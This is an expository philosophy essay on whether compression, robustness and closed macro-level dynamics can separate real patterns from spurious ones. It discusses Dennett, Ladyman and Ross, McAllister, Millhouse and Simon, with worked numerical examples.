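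The comparison with the bit map replaces Dennett's test of length, but it is harder to interpret. Logical depth counts steps of computation, and the definition does not make clear which steps to count. If they are the steps needed to print D, no encoding can take fewer than the bit map, because copying out a list is the quickest way to print it. If they are the steps needed to produce the encoding, a short encoding will usually pass, since printing a short string takes few steps, and the test is then close to Dennett's. Gliders were so useful because they let someone predict one distant event without calculating everything in between, and neither reading captures this.

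The last part of the definition, about other real patterns, is new and is meant to enforce a non-redundancy principle. Suñé and Martínez state this principle as admitting all and only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data fully. Aames traces the principle to an example in Dennett's early work. Someone can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room at 68 degrees, believes the room is at 64 and decides to turn on the furnace. But a simple rule about temperatures predicts the same behavior, so the beliefs are redundant. By contrast, anyone who stops attributing beliefs and goals to a chess computer loses a great deal of predictive power.

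On Dennett's account, whether a pattern is redundant depends on how much error an observer will tolerate. Ladyman and Ross thought this made existence depend too much on the observer, since almost any way of compressing data is indispensable to somebody. They therefore judge redundancy relative to every device that the laws of physics allow. To decide which computations are possible, they use Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Restricting the test to physically possible devices also excludes an imagined predictor with unlimited computing power.

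Aames replies that physical possibility is just as arbitrary a standard as human ability. Nobody knows the total energy of the universe, which may be zero, and it would be odd if a pattern's existence depended on the energy available in some chosen region, such as the solar system. The point about zero is weak, because a computer needs energy that can do work, and such energy can be available even if the universe's total is zero. The point about regions is better, because a device can use only the energy within its reach, which depends on where and when somebody builds it, and Ladyman and Ross wanted a standard that doesn't vary with the observer's circumstances.

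### Two hundred megabytes of noise

Suñé and Martínez argue that the definition fails to exclude redundant patterns. They first restate it using Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program, in place of logical depth. Most of the philosophical literature on real patterns uses K, and their example is logically shallow, so they expect the change to make no difference to it. (Anyone who prefers depth, they say, can put it back.) In their version, R is real if there is a dataset D such that

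- I(D:R) > 0, so that having R shortens the description of D; and
- there is no S with K(D|S) = 0 and K(S) < K(R), so that nothing simpler than R reproduces all of D.

They then join three random 200 MB strings, A1, A2 and A3, to make a 600 MB string A. They put two copies of A end to end to make a 1,200 MB dataset D. Since A is random, K(D) is about 600 MB.

A is clearly a real pattern in D. Given A, a program of about 54 bytes prints D, and no string shorter than A would allow so short a program. A1 also seems real, since a researcher who noticed that A1 occurs twice would have learned something about D. Given A1, a program that prints D still has to contain A2 and A3, so K(D|A1) is about 400 MB and the saving is 200 MB.

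Let Q be A1 followed by 200 MB of fresh random digits. Q saves as much as A1, because a program can discard the second half and use only A1. Q is also 400 MB long, while reproducing D takes a string of at least 600 MB. So Q counts as real, even though half of it has nothing to do with D.

The problem arises because the definition admits a pattern that carries some information about D, but excludes it only if a rival reproduces the whole of D. The definition therefore admits every informative string with a K below 600 MB, and one could add nearly 400 MB of noise to A1 before the definition rejected the result. Restoring the separate clause on projectibility would not help, because Q contains A1 and so supports every prediction that A1 supports.

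It would be no good simply to discard the longer of two informative strings. The first half of A2 is shorter than A1, but it carries different information. Suñé and Martínez therefore compare what the strings contribute. They call Q *D-dispensable* if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation means that Q does not help describe D for someone who already has P. The inequality ensures that the simpler of the two is kept. Under the new definition, a pattern is real if, for at least one dataset D, it carries information about D and is not D-dispensable.

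With A1 as P, this removes Q, because A1 is half as long as Q and someone who has A1 still needs about 400 MB to describe D, whether or not they also have Q. A1 remains, because no string much shorter than 200 MB could contain everything A1 contributes. A remains for the same reason.

But the repair still counts some arbitrary composites as real, similar to the trout-turkey. For example, the last 100 MB of A1 joined to the first 100 MB of A3 counts as real because it contains no noise, saves 200 MB, and can't be replaced by a much shorter string.

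| String | K of the string | Further bits needed for D | Original verdict | Repaired verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | about 54 bytes | real | real |
| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB | real | real |
| Q (A1 plus noise) | 400 MB | 400 MB | real | not real |
| End of A1 plus start of A3 | 200 MB | 400 MB | real | real |

The new definition also does not satisfy the non-redundancy principle as Suñé and Martínez state it. Anyone who has A can reconstruct D without a separate entry for A1, yet both A and A1 count as real. They welcome this because they think long pieces of A are intuitively real patterns. The definition removes padding but still leaves a great deal of overlap.

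Another weakness is that the formulas do not check whether D compresses in the first place. The first half of a record of a million coin tosses shortens the description of the whole record by half a million bits, and nothing much shorter does the same. Suñé and Martínez can exclude it only because they reserve the word "pattern" for whatever makes data compressible. And as they admit, anyone can make a random string real by joining it to a copy of itself and calling the result a dataset. They answer that the data have to come from actual empirical research, and leave it to others to specify what qualifies. (James McAllister denies that empirical data compress at all.)

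K also does not account for how long a program runs, so the repaired definition is no longer limited to what a physically possible device could do. Ladyman and Ross had relied on that limit to make redundancy objective without assuming unlimited computing power.

### Patterns in what?

In the megabyte example, D is a record that somebody has. It is less obvious what a real fluid is a pattern in. Wallace treats a fluid as a pattern in the behaviour of atoms, so that a real pattern relates a higher level to a lower one. He notes that Ladyman and Ross instead take real patterns to relate things to phenomena at the same level. On their view, a fluid is a pattern in phenomena such as flow and pressure, and atoms are patterns in other phenomena.

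On Wallace's reading, the bit map of a fluid would list the state of every atom, which nobody has ever written down. On Ladyman and Ross's reading, it would be closer to a laboratory's raw measurements. Their reading also allows them to hold that there are real patterns "all the way down", with no bottom level made of something else. But it requires a separate explanation of how the fluid relates to its atoms, which Wallace finds in the mathematical derivation of fluid dynamics from atomic physics. Ladyman does not keep strictly to one reading. In his chapter for the 2026 MIT Press volume on real patterns, he compares a gas's particles to the bit map and its pressure and temperature to gliders.

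This difference doesn't show up in the Game of Life, because its grid is both the bottom level and the only data there are. Ladyman also warns that scientific patterns, unlike the game's gliders, are usually lossy. Someone who knows a lone glider's position, its heading and which of its four shapes it currently has can recover the state of every cell exactly. Boyle's law says that the pressure of a gas at fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. It holds only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly, and nobody can work back from it to the molecules. This is a problem for any version of non-redundancy that refers to lossless reconstruction, since people who measure pressure are not trying to reconstruct molecules.

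Gliders also lack what Ladyman calls triangulation, which is confirmation by several independent kinds of measurement. Henri Poincaré, for example, refused to accept atoms until Jean Perrin's work showed that "totally different processes" gave matching values for the number of atoms in a fixed quantity of matter. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale evidence from rocks and fossils, and accepted them after studying magnetism on the ocean floor. Physicists concluded that cosmic rays were charged particles and not photons because the Earth's magnetic field affected their intensity.

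Ladyman distinguishes a point about knowledge, that independent lines of evidence make a theory more credible, from his view that a real object manifests itself in more than one way. By this standard, he considers hurricanes, people and social structures as real as molecules, so far as they too appear in different kinds of data.

Triangulation is not part of the two-clause definition, which a pattern confined to one dataset could satisfy. Still, it fits well with compression. Once one experiment has fixed the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen, reports of other experiments can use that number without restating it, so the records share information even though the instruments have little in common. An accidental regularity in one record would be very unlikely to shorten the others. It would also be hard to find a second kind of measurement that picked out the end of A1 joined to the start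 of A3. Triangulation therefore helps exclude some spurious patterns that the formal repair does not, though nobody has yet stated it as precisely as that repair.

Wallace has a more general doubt about definitions of this kind. Ladyman and Ross require a real pattern to be compressible from a physically possible perspective, and Wallace asks what sort of truth this is and how anyone could discover it. If two supporters of real patterns complete the definition differently, it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement. The case of Q suggests that intuition would play a part. Suñé and Martínez reject the original definition because it breaks a principle that Ladyman and Ross accept, but they also rely on a judgement that A1 is real and padding is not.

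### The exchange in *Metascience*

*Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), published in the journal *Metascience*, contains three critical essays on the book and a response from Ladyman and Ross. The critics mostly sympathised with the book's demand that metaphysicians take science seriously, but they had more trouble with its positive theory.

Katherine Hawley could not work out whether individual objects exist on this theory. She quoted one passage that calls them "epistemological book-keeping devices" and another that calls them second-order real patterns. If only real patterns exist, the first passage suggests that there are no individual objects and the second that there are. Ladyman and Ross replied that modern physics requires unfamiliar concepts, and that distinctions metaphysicians draw without regard to science almost never fit the science. They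 conceded that their account of structure was incomplete but did not say which passage to believe. Aames suggests a sensible reading, on which tables and chairs are real but are not individuals in the philosopher's sense of things that could exist independently of their relations to anything else. That reading fits most of what Hawley quotes, but not the claim that individuals are real patterns.

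Paul Humphreys asked what makes a structure physical and not merely mathematical. Ladyman and Ross refuse to answer this in their book, which he called an evasion. They replied that they saw no reason to expect anyone to find a clear boundary between mathematics and fundamental physics. They may be right, but their definition of a real pattern needs some such boundary. For example, a short program can print the digits of π and, from the digits so far, calculate as many unobserved ones as anyone wants. Deciding whether that makes π part of the world is the same problem Suñé and Martínez faced when they had to say which datasets count.

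Humphreys also objected to the special place of fundamental physics in the book. Ladyman and Ross hold that scientists should reject any hypothesis in another science that conflicts with fundamental physics. Humphreys answered that many large-scale phenomena, even within physics, do not depend on the details of the most basic theories, so researchers have to study them on their own terms. Ladyman and Ross granted in their reply that plenty of good science proceeds this way. They did not expect fundamental physics to explain the specific nature of chairs, and claimed only that it constrains every measurement.

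Ladyman and Ross argue that successful theories predict new phenomena because they describe the world's modal structure, meaning the relations among phenomena that involve necessity, possibility and probability. Kyle Stanford objected that this only restates the success, since saying that a relation would hold in untested cases already implies that predictions about those cases will come true. Ladyman and Ross answered that believing that theories describe modal structure changes what scientists do. Someone who thinks that an old law describes real structure has a reason to recover it from the new theory, as Einstein did with the classical equation for gravity. This shows that the belief is useful, but it does not explain why the theories' predictions succeed.

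He then used the theory's claim that existence is relative to scale as an objection to it. If the patterns that biologists find do not correspond neatly to those of fundamental physics, the structure of physics cannot explain why biologists predict successfully. The explanation has to come from biological structure, which biologists sometimes abandon. In the nineteenth century J. F. Meckel correctly predicted that human embryos would have gill slits at some stage. He based the prediction on the idea that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. Biologists now reject that idea and explain the gill slits by common descent.

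Ladyman and Ross replied that Meckel's idea was an over-generalisation from limited observations and had never described a structure. They said the structures relevant to biology are mathematical generalisations about what information biological processes can and cannot transmit. This answers the example but creates a serious problem for their view, because scientists recognise few of the viruses, trout and other things that Ladyman and Ross count as real on the basis of a theorem about information. Their own definition offered a better reply, that common descent could make the older pattern redundant because it also accounts for the gill slits and for much that the older idea got wrong. This would require showing that common descent has less logical depth than Meckel's idea, and nobody has measured the logical depth of either.

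## Whether compression separates real patterns from spurious ones

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross all assume that some patterns in data reflect the world and others do not. The philosopher James McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that nobody can distinguish the two kinds, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He calls a pattern real if it is evidence of some structure in the world, where a structure is one of the many causes that together produce the data.

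### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister argues that every dataset contains every pattern, with more or less noise, because any list of measurements equals any other list of the same length plus a remainder, found by subtracting the second list from the first entry by entry. He first used this point in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), against James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that patterns in data are evidence of a fairly small number of stable phenomena.

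Scientists find several patterns in one dataset. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and oceanographers attribute this ellipsoid to the Earth's rotation. The sea surface also has broad hills and valleys. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed in the crust and mantle. Smaller local differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, come from tides, currents, wind and salinity. Oceanographers accept all of these patterns, although the local ones are more complicated than the ellipsoid and leave smaller errors.

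But one could also subtract the digits of π, read as heights in metres. Anyone who calls the ellipsoid real and the π pattern spurious needs a test, and McAllister sets two conditions on it. The test can't assume we already know what structures the world contains, since that is what we're trying to find out. It also can't depend on our choices or interests. For example, a rule that only patterns with less than 10% noise are real would be a convention, and conventions don't determine what exists.

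McAllister models his argument on Einstein's 1905 argument about magnets and conductors. Physicists had distinguished two phenomena, depending on whether the magnet or the conductor was moving through the ether. The galvanometer readings were the same in both cases, so Einstein concluded that there was only one phenomenon. McAllister likewise asks for a detectable difference between real and spurious patterns, and says there isn't one.

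His positive argument is that the world causes the whole of every dataset, so some set of causes must be responsible for each component, including the π component. This doesn't follow. A restaurant bill of 100 euros can be split into 37 and 63 even if nobody ordered anything for 37 euros. If the Earth spun faster, oceanographers would have to fit a flatter ellipsoid, but no change in the sea would give them a reason to change the digits of π.

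McAllister's example of starlight is more persuasive. Astronomers studying stars used to disregard the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their spectra. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels varied during the twentieth century, so data that one researcher discards as noise can be evidence for another. But ozone absorbs the same wavelengths in every spectrum, which makes its lines easy to predict and compress, so they would pass the tests that the π pattern fails.

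### What the remainder costs

We can apply Dennett's test by counting bits. Suppose someone records a million sea heights to the nearest centimetre. The heights range over 20 kilometres, so each has two million possible values and takes 21 bits. Subtracting the ellipsoid leaves heights that range over about 200 metres and take 15 bits each. The ellipsoid therefore saves about six million bits, minus the few needed to write down its formula. Subtracting digits of π saves nothing, because the remaining heights still range over 20 kilometres.

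McAllister says that the remainder is about as complex as the original data. If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity (K), that is true of every simple pattern, good or bad. A short program can add the ellipsoid back to the remainder to recover the data, so their K values can't differ by much more than the length of that program. The shortest program for the data already exploits the ellipsoid. The difference between the ellipsoid and π appears only when we compare ordinary listings, number by number.

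If every subtraction reveals a pattern, then a list of zeros is a pattern in every dataset, with the entire dataset as its remainder. McAllister can use the word this way, but then we learn nothing about a dataset from being told that it contains a pattern, so we can hardly learn anything about the world that produced the data.

### Noise thresholds

McAllister also argues against the requirement that a real pattern be projectible. Suppose patterns P and Q both fit a first set of yes-or-no data with 10% errors. In a second set, P again has 10% errors, but Q has 30%. Most people would say P is projectible and Q is not. McAllister answers that we have only learned how noisy Q is in the second set, and that nothing makes 10% the boundary between what exists and what doesn't. He adds that if we put every observation in science into one dataset, the order in which the observations arrived would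 be irrelevant.

He is right about the 10%. But the error rate of someone who ignores the pattern provides another threshold, one that nobody has to choose. Aames's run of ten sixes fails by this standard, because on later throws "always six" does no better than "always four". Q's 30% error rate is much better than the 50% from tossing a coin, so Dennett would count Q as real too, just as he counts the bar code that Jones bets on.

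The enormous size of the dataset isn't a problem either, because we can divide it however we like, look for patterns in one part and check them against the rest. In a record of a million die throws, compressing a run of ten sixes could save at most 26 bits, and just stating where the run begins takes about 20.

### Rearranging the background

McAllister's objection to compression is that the best description of a dataset depends on its noise, which comes from causes unrelated to the pattern. Suppose, for example, that some structure in the world produces sixteen digits by repeating "01", and that nothing produces the rival pattern, "0011" repeated. Background causes then flip some of the digits.

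In the first experiment, the background causes flip the 5th and 10th digits, which gives 0101110100010101. For the second experiment, someone rearranges the background causes so that they flip the 2nd, 3rd, 6th, 7th, 10th and 11th digits, which gives 0011001100110101. As in Gładziejewski's example, the score is the length of the repeated block plus one bit for each error.

| Description | First experiment | Second experiment |
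|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 2 + 2 = 4 bits | 2 + 6 = 8 bits |
| Repeat 0011 | 4 + 8 = 12 bits | 4 + 2 = 6 bits |
| Verbatim copy | 16 bits | 16 bits |

The structure behind "01" works as it did before, but the spurious pattern now gives the shorter description. McAllister concludes that compression is an unreliable guide to what is real.

However, all six flips are in places where the two patterns differ. Whoever rearranged the background put "0011" into the data, so in the second experiment something does produce it. In a longer record, random flips would be very unlikely to make "0011" fit better than the other pattern. Suppose there are a thousand digits and the background flips each one with probability one quarter. The patterns differ in 500 places, and "0011" has fewer errors only if more than 250 of those places flip. The expected number is 125, and 250 is about thirteen standard deviations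 above it.

The example does count against any test that accepts only the best pattern in each dataset, because such a test would reject "01" in the second experiment. Dennett's test accepts it, since 8 bits is less than 16. Ladyman and Ross require a pattern to be needed in at least one dataset, and "01" is needed in the first experiment. (McAllister takes their definition to allow only one real pattern per dataset, but several passed in Suñé and Martínez's megabyte example.) A background that flipped half the digits at random would hide "01" completely. So compressing a long record is good evidence that a pattern is real, but failing to compress a single dataset is weak evidence that it isn't.

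Suñé and Martínez's requirement that datasets come from actual research doesn't affect this example, because someone could really carry out the second experiment. The requirement also makes existence depend on which projects people happen to pursue, which violates McAllister's condition about interests. A better requirement would be that someone could obtain the data by measurement, whether or not anyone has.

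### Robust patterns

McAllister made his strongest claim in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), concluding that we must think of the world as showing "all possible structures". In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, published the same year, Brading replied to his work up to that point. She accepted that every pattern fits every dataset with some remainder, but thought that little followed from this.

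Her analogy is Newton's first law, which says that a body moves uniformly in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Logically, we could declare any body, even a swinging pendulum, to be moving uniformly, and then invent forces to account for how everything else moves. The law still has content because, under some standards of uniform motion, bodies obey simple force laws that depend on only a few of their properties. There might have been no such standard.

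In the same way, Brading argues, only some patterns are robust. Researchers find them again when they repeat a procedure and when they use a different one. The Earth's bulge at the equator, for example, shows up in land surveys and in the orbits of satellites. This is close to what Ladyman calls triangulation.

Researchers do have to decide how much noise to allow, and they rely on existing theory to design the second procedure. Brading admits that this might be circular. But Newton's first law involves a similar circle, and she thinks it is up to McAllister to show that this one is vicious. If he can't, only a general scepticism is left, which would apply to any knowledge.

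McAllister had also considered whether robustness comes from the human mind. Brading answers that this leads to a form of idealism, which would make it much less surprising that the world beyond our minds contains every pattern. She concedes that different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests. Robustness therefore doesn't give a single correct list of the world's structures, and she leaves open whether there is one.

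I doubt that any account could fully meet both of McAllister's conditions. Wallace describes the derivation of fluid dynamics from atomic physics as "simply a piece of mathematics". That makes it independent of our interests, but it assumes that atoms exist. Einstein's argument about magnets assumed that galvanometers work. McAllister's own view assumes that the contributions of different causes add up, but some causes multiply one another's effects. It also assumes that someone has chosen to measure sea heights rather than something else.

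His condition about interests is reasonable if it applies only to how many bits the ellipsoid saves. People choose what to measure and how precisely, but once they have, the number of bits saved doesn't depend on their interests.

### Simple models and compressed data

Tyler Millhouse, who is sympathetic to Dennett, raises a different doubt. Dennett treated large-scale models, which are much simpler than small-scale ones, as compressed records of a system's fine-grained behaviour. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

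A simple model can show that there is a pattern in the quantity it predicts, given its inputs, without showing that the micro-level description compresses. Suppose an estate agent uses a statistical model to predict the price of a house from its floor area and location. The model may be short and accurate, and it would help someone compress the column of prices. But it doesn't compress the floor areas, which it needs as inputs, or a description of the bricks. The same is true of Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life. "It will take the queen" is an excellent prediction, but nobody could use it to reconstruct ten trillion cells.

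Compression also doesn't settle whether the things a model mentions are really there. Suppose a record contains only the lists that go into a computer and the sorted lists that come out. Two sorting methods, selection sort and merge sort, give the same output, so a model that attributes either one to the computer predicts the record perfectly. Recorded running times would distinguish the methods, since for a thousand numbers selection sort takes on the order of a million steps and merge sort about ten thousand. But Dennett doesn't say how rich a dataset has to be before we can draw conclusions about what exists.

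Millhouse's second proposal judges a pattern by how much work it takes to read the model into the physical system, rather than by how much the model shortens the data. The Santa Fe Institute summarised the idea in 2021 as the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern. The institute's example is researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

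A correlation in one small volume of a scan is suspicious because it could easily arise by chance. If the scan covers 10,000 such volumes, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a spurious correlation, we should expect about ten of them. Specifying one volume among 10,000 takes more than 13 bits, while treating a one-in-a-thousand coincidence as a real pattern saves only about 10, so the interpretation makes the description longer.

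### The rock that plays chess

Millhouse (2019) formalizes the proposal for computers in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, treating an interpretation of a physical system as two functions. One maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine. The other maps the machine's inputs to things that someone could do to the system. If the machine would have responded differently to another input, the system must also have responded differently to the corresponding action. The best of the rival interpretations is the one with the lowest K.

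The main target is an argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which Curtis-Trudel (2024) sets out in detail in *Computation in Context*. A rock lying in the sun passes through an enormous number of micro-level states. If we label these successive states with the successive states of any program, such as one that plays chess, the rock goes through every step of that program in the right order. The argument depends only on how many states the rock has, so it implies that the same rock runs every other program too.

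If that were right, it would be useless to say that something computes. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a robot in an obstacle course. If the robot is running every pathfinding program at once, we can't predict which way it will go, but whichever way it goes, some program will fit.

Millhouse's criterion counts the bits needed to assign labels to physical states. Suppose the chess program runs for a million steps and each of its states takes a thousand bits to specify. A table that pairs these states with states of the rock would take about a billion bits. A laptop needs only a far shorter rule, which maps high voltage to 1 and low voltage to 0 and specifies how the memory cells are laid out. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a passage in which Millhouse says that mappings are simpler when the physical states under one label resemble each other and differ from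 those under other labels.

A shorter interpretation of the rock uses its temperature as a clock. Since the rock warms steadily in the sun, we can run the chess program ourselves for the number of steps that corresponds to its temperature. This interpretation is only slightly longer than the chess program. But it is wrong about what would have happened if the opponent had made a different move, because the rock would have warmed in the same way. We could fix that by attaching a device that records the opponent's moves, but the interpretation would still contain the entire chess program, and the rock would supply only the time. Millhouse judges the length of an interpretation relative to the complexity of the machine, so this one should score badly.

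The criterion doesn't always give a single answer. For example, some circuits output a high voltage only if both inputs are high. Such a circuit computes AND if high means 1, but OR if high means 0, as it did in some early computers. The two rules are equally short, so the criterion doesn't favor either.

Curtis-Trudel would let the context decide. He borrows an example from Gottlob Frege, who observed that the same pile of cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. Once we choose what to count, the number isn't up to us. This works well for AND and OR. For the rock, I prefer Millhouse's answer because it explains why the chess labels are bad, rather than just noting that no scientist has a use for them.

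Ordinary computers are a possible counterexample because they use virtual memory, which scatters a program's data around the physical memory and could make the mapping from hardware to program very complicated. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse replies that critics have overstated the complexity. One reason to agree is that the computer keeps a table of where everything is, so an interpretation can refer to that table instead of listing every location. The paper also notes that, on this view, running a program is a matter of degree. That seems right for brains, but it means that the criterion ranks patterns without drawing a sharp line between real and spurious ones.

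### Grue

All of these tests measure simplicity by length, and length depends on the language. The standard example is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

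If a word counts as simpler when its definition doesn't mention a date, then whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language starts with. English speakers need a date to define "grue". But a community that grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

This problem is even more extreme for compression, as the earlier example of the operating system that prints the human genome showed. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, describes a general method that works for any string. The string is stored in a computer that prints it whenever the input begins with 1. Otherwise, the computer drops the first digit and behaves normally. Such a machine can compress even a million coin tosses to a single bit.

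Petersen responds that a small general-purpose computer is more natural than a rigged one, just as many philosophers think green is more natural than grue. The standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity recommends a small reference machine, whose number of states times number of symbols is less than 30. This is sensible advice, but that product measures a machine's size in a particular notation, so a speaker of the grue language could raise the same objection again.

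The additive constant between simple machines is typically a few thousand bits, whereas the ellipsoid saved about six million, so the ellipsoid remains a pattern in any language that isn't designed to favour or penalise it. Likewise, no ordinary change of language will offset the billion-bit table needed to describe a rock as a chess player.

With small datasets, the verdict can depend on the choice of language. The bar code saves so little on Dennett's frame A that a change of language could easily reverse the result. The scores for the sixteen-digit strings are meaningful only because the scoring rule is fixed in advance. For a rigged machine, the constant is about as large as the data, so it guarantees nothing. Testing predictions helps, because a stored record of past coin tosses doesn't help compress future ones.

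Prediction can't separate green from grue until the date arrives, because both hypotheses fit every emerald observed before then. Each new emerald adds the same number of bits to both descriptions, so whichever was shorter at the start stays shorter, however much data is collected. After the date, each green emerald is an exception to the grue hypothesis. Suppose the constant is 100 bits and each exception takes 10 bits to record. After about ten such emeralds, "emeralds are green" becomes the shorter description even in the grue language. The constant therefore limits how long speakers of the two languages can disagree after the date, but it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind before it.

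## When a macro-level description follows its own laws

Compression tests compare the lengths of descriptions, which depend on the language used. Another test uses how a system changes over time. A macro-level description passes this test if its present state is enough to predict its future, so that adding the micro-level details would not improve the prediction.

Suppose we know the state of every molecule in a gas and want its pressure, volume and temperature a minute from now. We can calculate the motion of every molecule for a minute and then work out the three values. Or we can work out the three values now and apply a law that takes present values to later ones. If the two routes give the same answer from every starting state, the macro-level description is closed. In symbols, let C be the coarse-graining, E one step of micro-level change and M one step of macro-level change. Closure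 means that

C(E(x)) = M(C(x))

for every micro-level state x. Mathematicians draw the two routes as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, use this diagram to define emergence. They require the coarse-graining to stay the same over time, because someone who could adjust it at every moment could make the two routes agree whatever the system did.

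### Four states in two blocks

Suppose a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with probabilities that depend only on its present state, has four states and moves once per tick. States 1 and 2 form the left block, and states 3 and 4 form the right block. From any state, the system crosses to the other block with probability 0.1. Whichever block it ends up in, it is equally likely to land in either of that block's states.

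If the system starts in state 1, after one tick it is in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.45 each, and in state 3 or state 4 with probability 0.05 each. Adding these up by block gives 0.9 for the left and 0.1 for the right. Someone who knew only that the system started in the left block would predict the same probabilities. This holds for every starting state, so the block description is exactly closed.

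*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) states the general condition, which mathematicians call lumpability. For any two blocks, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving to the second. A textbook example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where the chance of a nice day tomorrow is a quarter whether today is rainy or snowy. We can therefore merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and predict nice days just as well. We can't merge rain with nice weather, because the chance of snow tomorrow is a quarter after rain but half after a nice day.

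Now suppose state 1 leaves the left block with probability 0.05 and state 2 with probability 0.15, while the right block is unchanged. The average is still 0.1, but anyone who knows the exact state can predict better than someone who knows only the block. How much better depends on how fast the system mixes inside the block. The table gives the probability that the system stays in the left block for ten ticks in a row.

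| Exit probabilities of states 1 and 2 | Mixing inside the block | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Prediction from the block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | any | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | complete at every tick | 0.368 | 0.329 | 0.349 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | none | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.349 |

With complete mixing, the starting state affects only the first chance to exit. After that, a system still in the block is equally likely to be in either state. Without mixing, the starting state matters for as long as the system stays, and the exit probability drifts. If a large number of such systems start evenly split between states 1 and 2, those in state 2 tend to leave first, and after twenty ticks the remaining systems leave with a probability of only about 0.06.

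Weaker links between the blocks also reduce the error. With complete mixing, the predicted probability of staying in the block is 5.6% higher if we know the system starts in state 1 than if we know only the block. If both exit probabilities were a hundred times smaller, it would be only 0.05% higher.

A description can be exactly closed without being useful. If we keep the exit probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 with complete mixing, but group state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4, the system lands in each group with probability one half, whatever state it starts from. This description is exactly closed, but it amounts to a series of fair coin tosses. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, point out that pure noise is always closed, and so is a description that puts every state in a single group. A useful macro-level description has to be nearly closed, and its present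 state has to carry information about its future.

Sorting gases by how many molecules are a prime number of nanometres from a wall is little help in predicting what the gases will do later. An air molecule moves at roughly 500 metres per second, so it crosses a nanometre in about two picoseconds. An unusual count therefore disappears almost at once, and after that the count depends on little except how many molecules the box holds. By contrast, unusually high pressure in a sealed box lasts, and it affects how hard the gas will push on a piston a minute later.

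### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. He sets the rate of heat flow per degree of temperature difference at 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, and at 1 or 2 through the wall of a room.

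Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and later responds to them only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

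Ando and Simon had worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). They represented such a system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same behaviour in a Markov chain with two blocks. After a fairly small number of steps, the system's position within its block no longer depends on where in the block it started. Much later, its position no longer depends on which block it started in either. According to *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019), the proportions that each block settles into early remain approximately right in the long run.

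The block description is therefore most useful during a window of time. Before then, details inside the blocks still matter, and afterward little is left to predict. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* cites numerical work suggesting that the approximation is quite robust when the window is long.

Weak links between blocks don't guarantee a long window. Courtois (1975) showed in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that the error depends on both the strongest link between blocks and how hard it is to split each block further. A room with a well-insulated partition down the middle needs two thermometers, however thick its outer walls are. The four-state chain without mixing has the same problem.

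Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature. One reason he gave is that complex things evolve much faster if they can be built from stable parts. He also thought such systems might seem common because people fail to notice or understand systems that lack this structure. Even in his own examples the structure is imperfect. Most prices in an economy depend mainly on a few other prices, but household consumption has strong links to nearly every industry. Weak links may also matter more when someone deliberately exploits them.

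### Kettles, viruses and trout-turkeys

Franklin and Robertson use a similar idea to decide which large-scale things exist. They count something as emergent, and therefore real, if it takes part in macro-level regularities that are novel and that screen off lower-level details.

Screening off has two parts. Let A be the fact that the water in a kettle boils, B the fact that the water is at 100°C, and LLD a lower-level description of its molecules. The molecules have to matter to begin with, so for a suitable description

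P(A|LLD) > P(A).

Franklin and Robertson call this unconditional relevance. The second part is conditional irrelevance:

P(A|B and LLD) = P(A|B).

Once we know the temperature, learning more about the molecules doesn't change the probability that the water boils. Likewise, in the four-state chain with equal exit probabilities, once we know the current block, learning the exact state doesn't change the probabilities for the next block.

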